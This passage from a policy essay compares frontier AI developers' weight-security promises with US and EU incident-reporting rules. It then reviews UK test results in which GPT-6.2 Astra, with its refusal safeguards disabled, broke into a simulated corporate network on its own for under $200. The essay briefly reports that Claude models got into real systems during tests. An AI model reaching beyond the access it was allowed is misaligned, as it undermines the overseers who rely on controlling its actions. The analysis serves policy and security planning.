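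Anthropic's way of releasing models adds to the problem. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. Every server that runs the public model therefore also holds the restricted one. Fable 5 has broader filters around it, but these would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was glad that Anthropic had disclosed so much but thought it wrong to leave weight security at ASL-3. He was especially worried about "Model 2", which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. His worry is reasonable, but Anthropic handled disclosure better than in the spring, when the public learned of Mythos by accident. This time it announced an unreleased model in a long technical report, with test results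 and no launch campaign.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The three companies describe weight security so differently that their approaches are hard to compare. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead requires a set of security controls for any model OpenAI rates as highly capable in a dangerous field. It lists kinds of measures, such as layered defences, limits on access and independent audits, without tying them to RAND's levels.

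Anthropic states most explicitly which attackers it does not expect to stop. Of the three, only DeepMind treats hacking ability as a reason for a particular RAND level. That level, SL2, is low for a model like Mythos because it is not meant to stop a crime syndicate. None of these documents gives outsiders a way to check whether the protections work.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by writing that it does not protect against sophisticated insiders. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney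 general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before the public does.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish safety frameworks and assessments of their models' risks.

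In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how. Each company must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include both outsiders without state backing and insiders. The only insiders Anthropic's standard includes are employees without access to the systems that process weights. It is up to European regulators to decide whether that is enough.

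In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for large AI developers in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would have to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats", in proportion to the harm a theft could do. They would test their defences regularly, including against insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found. These rules appear to require more than Anthropic promises in its own policy.

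### Which incidents a company would have to report

All four sets of rules require developers to report certain incidents to a government body, but they define those incidents very differently. The table gives the part of each definition that concerns security.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | March leaks | April access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or changing or copying them, if it results in death or injury | 15 days | No | No |
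| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | 72 hours | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the copying of its weights | 5 days | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic's proposal | Unauthorised copying of weights, or malicious changes to them | 15 days | No | No |

In the March leaks, Anthropic exposed a blog draft, some website files and the source code of a product. No definition of a reportable incident covers any of these. This seems right, since a duty to report every leaked announcement would give officials too many trivial reports to handle.

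The April access is a harder case. The outsiders used the model but did not access its weights, and nobody is known to have been harmed, so the incident meets neither California's definition nor Anthropic's. The European wording might cover it, because copied weights are only one example of a serious breach. The outsiders had access for two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and a regulator could reasonably call that serious.

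New York came close to covering the April access. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025, before it was amended, listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic would have had to consider carefully whether the access met that condition.

Anthropic's proposal would instead require any outside company with privileged or early access to a model to protect that access properly, particularly if the model has weakened safeguards. The data-labelling companies fit this description quite well. But the duty is to prevent incidents, so an agency would not necessarily hear about one that happened anyway.

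The definitions differ most over a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose a criminal group copied the weights of Mythos and hid them for a year. Under SB 53, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody had yet died or been injured. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it, and under the European code within five. Anthropic's version is clearly better here, because a report that arrives after the first injury is too late for other developers to look for the same intruder or for software makers to prepare for attacks.

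The definitions also don't clearly cover incidents in which Claude models get into real systems during tests. Both SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal cover loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. On 30 July Anthropic reported three such incidents, which it had found only when it reviewed past test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar pressed Anthropic on whether it had told any government body about the three incidents.

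### Attacks that cost less than $200

The security plans and laws described so far are based on assumptions about what different attackers can do. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results that cast doubt on some of them.

The AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier test networks contained weaknesses that the designers had planted for a model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's report, explains that for Zero Energy the designers worked through the likely attacks in advance, had the security design reviewed and planted no weaknesses, so a model had to find its own way in.

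OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute put the median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra, a slightly earlier model, succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)).

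The conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The third matters least, because real attackers often begin with some access too, such as a stolen password.

Other tests also suggest limits. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges and 39 percent of the "Hard" ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A frontier developer's best-protected systems are presumably closer in difficulty to the "Elite" challenges.

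Even so, the cost is surprisingly low by the standards of RAND's scale. In 2024 RAND gave its weakest class of attacker, the amateur, a budget of up to $1,000 and a few days. On that budget, an amateur with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could afford about six attempts on a network like Zero Energy. RAND's experts had expected amateurs to use known techniques and only much better-funded groups to do original research.

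Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover state-level groups, which Anthropic defines partly by their ability to build new attacks on unknown flaws. That distinction weakens if a criminal gang can rent or steal the same ability, because Anthropic then has to stop much more difficult attacks to keep the promise it made in 2025. The work needed to meet ASL-3 can grow every few months even if its wording stays the same.

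The effect would vary across a developer's network. The business side, with its mail, sales tools and personnel records, looks a lot like Zero Energy, and Cathedral's agents had already got into Anthropic's. A frontier developer should probably assume that a determined intruder will get into that part of the network. Protections that do not depend on flawless software should hold up better. A physical cap on outbound data limits the transfer rate regardless of the attacker's skill, and a model cannot press the button on an employee's security key, though it could trick the employee into pressing it.

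Detection also becomes more urgent. Anthropic closed the route to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which would be fast enough even against a five-hour attack, but it didn't hear about the route for two weeks. An attack that takes only hours leaves very little time for an outsider to report it.

For the moment, most criminals cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but they may soon have something similar. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the AI Security Institute's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a free equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about April and July 2027. The institute cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open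 models will repeat the most recent jumps, so those dates could easily be too early.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a leading model can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

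Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Frontier developers' one advantage over everyone else is that they can test their own networks with their strongest models before outsiders have them, and they need to use it quickly. Anthropic's deadline for its general hardening is 1 July 2027, near the end of the period in which, on the institute's figures, criminals could be downloading a model with comparable attack capabilities for free.
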